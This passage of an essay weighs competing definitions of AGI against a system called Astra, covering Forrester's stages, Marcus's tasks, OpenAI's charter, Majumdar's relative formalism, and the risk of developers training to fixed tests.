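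The research firm Forrester reached the opposite conclusion. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, the first called "competent". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that Astra has reached that stage. Astra wrote its own programming libraries while playing unfamiliar games, which Forrester counts as building tools. It also learned as it played, though it didn't retain what it learned after the run ended. Astra is weakest at collaboration, since it can clarify a goal through discussion but doesn't adapt to a colleague over several months.

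Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down a year early, but they are not fully consistent. Its definition of AGI requires autonomous action across domains, while the competent stage requires only effective action within a specific domain, under close supervision. A system could be "competent AGI" without being AGI by Forrester's own definition. The first stage is also supposed to include carrying out connected tasks over several days, and Forrester's assessment gives no evidence that Astra can do this.

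Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Marcus helped to develop the definition based on ten mental abilities, then answered Huang by citing ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The bet counts eight successes out of ten as strong evidence of generality. Marcus published the tasks at the end of 2024, before both the definition and Astra, so the timing does not support the accusation. But Forrester is right about how hard the tasks are. Three of them call for Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy discoveries. A machine that failed all three could score at most seven, so to reach eight it would have to meet a standard in one of these fields that very few people ever meet.

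OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, and the evidence on that is mixed. Business Standard reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. None of these figures compares Astra with a professional. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own comparison with professionals, out of the launch. Astra may well have done very well on it, but the launch gave no official answer to the charter's main question, whether the system outperforms people at such work.

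| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the word | Yes | It takes on tasks that its designers never planned for |
| Competent AGI (Forrester) | Yes, in Forrester's judgement | The standard allows supervision and learning that lasts for one session |
| Competent AGI (*Levels of AGI*) | Not shown | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults on a representative range of tasks |
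| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | There is no comparison with people across most paid work, and long workflows are a weakness |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown, and Marcus thinks not | It needs at least one achievement worthy of a major prize |
| Full marks on all ten mental abilities | No, if Forrester is right about its learning | It has to store new memories that last |

Two of these standards are called "Competent AGI", but one is much harder to meet than the other. There is also more agreement about Astra than the headlines suggest. Hardly anyone denies that Astra is broad or claims that it keeps what it learns. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus, who thinks Astra falls short of conventional definitions, accepts that it has made important progress in areas such as programming. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the meaning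 of AGI includes lasting memory, independence and expert skill.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, also breaks the claim down by definition, and settles on "proto-AGI". One definition he lists is Demis Hassabis's test of whether a machine trained only on what people knew in 1910 could arrive at general relativity. Albert Einstein did, but almost everyone else alive at the time would have failed, so this tests for something much rarer than general intelligence in people.

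### If generality is always relative

Majumdar argues that it is a mistake to look for a definition of AGI without qualifications. He writes the claim that a machine is AGI as AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B). A is the machine, 𝒯 is a family of tasks, μ is a probability distribution over those tasks, Π is the way of scoring performance, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. He argues that without the last four, the claim is undefined rather than false, like saying that a town is 30 miles away without saying from where.

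This is a serious problem for anyone who announces that AGI has arrived without specifying those four items. An operational definition can treat the problem as a list of what to specify, and the requirements about tasks, scoring and budget cover all four. Many useful descriptions are relative in the same way. For example, we call someone a strong swimmer if she swims well in the water people ordinarily swim in, even if she would drown in a hurricane.

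Majumdar also proves that a machine can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks. The risk depends on what counts as a small change. If a machine passes 95% of tasks and the threshold is 90%, replacing one task in a hundred can lower its score to no less than 94%, so the verdict could change only for a machine already near the threshold. But if a small change means slightly rewording every task, the score could in principle fall to zero. This is a real danger, because some models have done badly on reworded medical questions. Testers can deal with it by including reworded tasks in the sample.

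His last result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible machine, whether that machine is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to almost any interesting fact about what programs do, including whether a program always plays legal chess. Programmers test chess programs anyway and accept a high probability in place of a proof. The result matters more for a machine that is supposed to improve itself and certify its own generality at each step.

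### If people will never agree

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. Competent users of these concepts keep arguing about what they cover, because calling something a democracy is partly praise, and people value different things about democracy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI partly fits this description, because it is a term of praise with many components, and rival groups use it to their own advantage. Gallie also thought that the rivals must recognize a shared original example, and the paper leaves open whether AGI has one. People are the obvious candidate, but the rivals disagree about which human features matter. The paper predicts from this partial fit that better machines won't end the dispute.

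*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how definitions of AGI disagree by examining a typical claim that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels, a profile of mental abilities or learning. Economic definitions gave no clear answer. The claim is persuasive partly because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult", which comes from a demanding definition that requires strength across all the abilities, whereas the claim covers only "many tasks". One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact results are provisional, but this difference in requirements is clear from the wording.

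The prediction of endless dispute seems right, but an operational definition can still be useful. People disagree about what a decent life requires, so poverty is a contested concept too, but statisticians publish several poverty lines and we can say how many people fall below each one without first settling what justice demands. Similarly, a critic who thinks lasting memory is essential can still interpret a result under a definition that omits it. Publishing a definition doesn't force anyone to agree with it, but it makes it much easier to separate disagreements about the machine from disagreements about what "AGI" means.

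*Definitional alignment* adds that governments need to be able to challenge and revise definitions that come from elsewhere, which it calls definitional sovereignty. If a country wrote "AGI" into a law and let companies define the term, those companies would decide when the law applied.

### If developers train for the test

Any fixed test gives developers a reason to prepare their machines for it. Economists call this problem, which affects targets of all kinds, Goodhart's law. This problem is the best argument for separating the definition from the questions. A driving test uses the same standard every year, but the examiner chooses the route on the day, so learning one route by heart doesn't help much. If testers draw new tasks from a long list each time and keep them secret until the test, developers can prepare only by making the machine better at the whole list.

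A developer might train a machine on the listed tasks through thousands of narrow exercises. The machine would then have a wide range of skills, and the only remaining doubt would be whether it could handle tasks outside the list. Tasks written after its training would test that. They won't settle the question permanently, because testers tend to write new tasks that resemble old ones, and a clever developer can guess what they will write. Keeping the tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. Releasing each set after the test and never reusing it would mostly solve that problem.

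### Doing without the term

Many researchers would prefer to stop arguing about AGI altogether. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* (2025), a position paper by Blili-Hamelin and others, describes six traps that make it harder to tell hype from reality. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people believe they share a goal because they use the same word for it. The paper proposes naming specific goals and accepting that many are worth having.

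Forecasters have begun to do something like this. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and timelines for advanced AI, uses as one of its milestones an "automated coder", roughly a system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. This milestone is easier to recognize than AGI and bears directly on whether AI will speed up its own development. A system could reach it without being able to follow a film, so nobody would need to settle whether that ability is required.

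Astra shows how well a narrow milestone can work. OpenAI's safety rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. Business Standard reports that OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at that level and restricted its most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users. The company could make that decision without knowing whether Astra was AGI, and no one could have decided whether to restrict it just from knowing that it was AGI under any of the six standards above.

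Still, narrower milestones need most of the same details. A company that says it has an automated coder must explain how often the code works, who checks it and how much the computing costs, or it can shift that goalpost as easily as the one for AGI. A list of separate milestones also can't show whether one machine can handle whatever task it is given. Ten specialized systems might reach ten milestones and all fail at an eleventh task. People who want to know whether one machine can do this still need a measure of generality, though they could call it that and publish it as a score without waiting for AGI to arrive.

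The term would be hard to retire. Companies raise money with it, newspapers put it in headlines, and OpenAI's charter still contains a promise that depends on it. If researchers stopped defining it, people with something to sell would decide what it means. It would be sensible to base laws, safety rules and forecasts on specific abilities, and to expect anyone who announces AGI to say which definition they are using.
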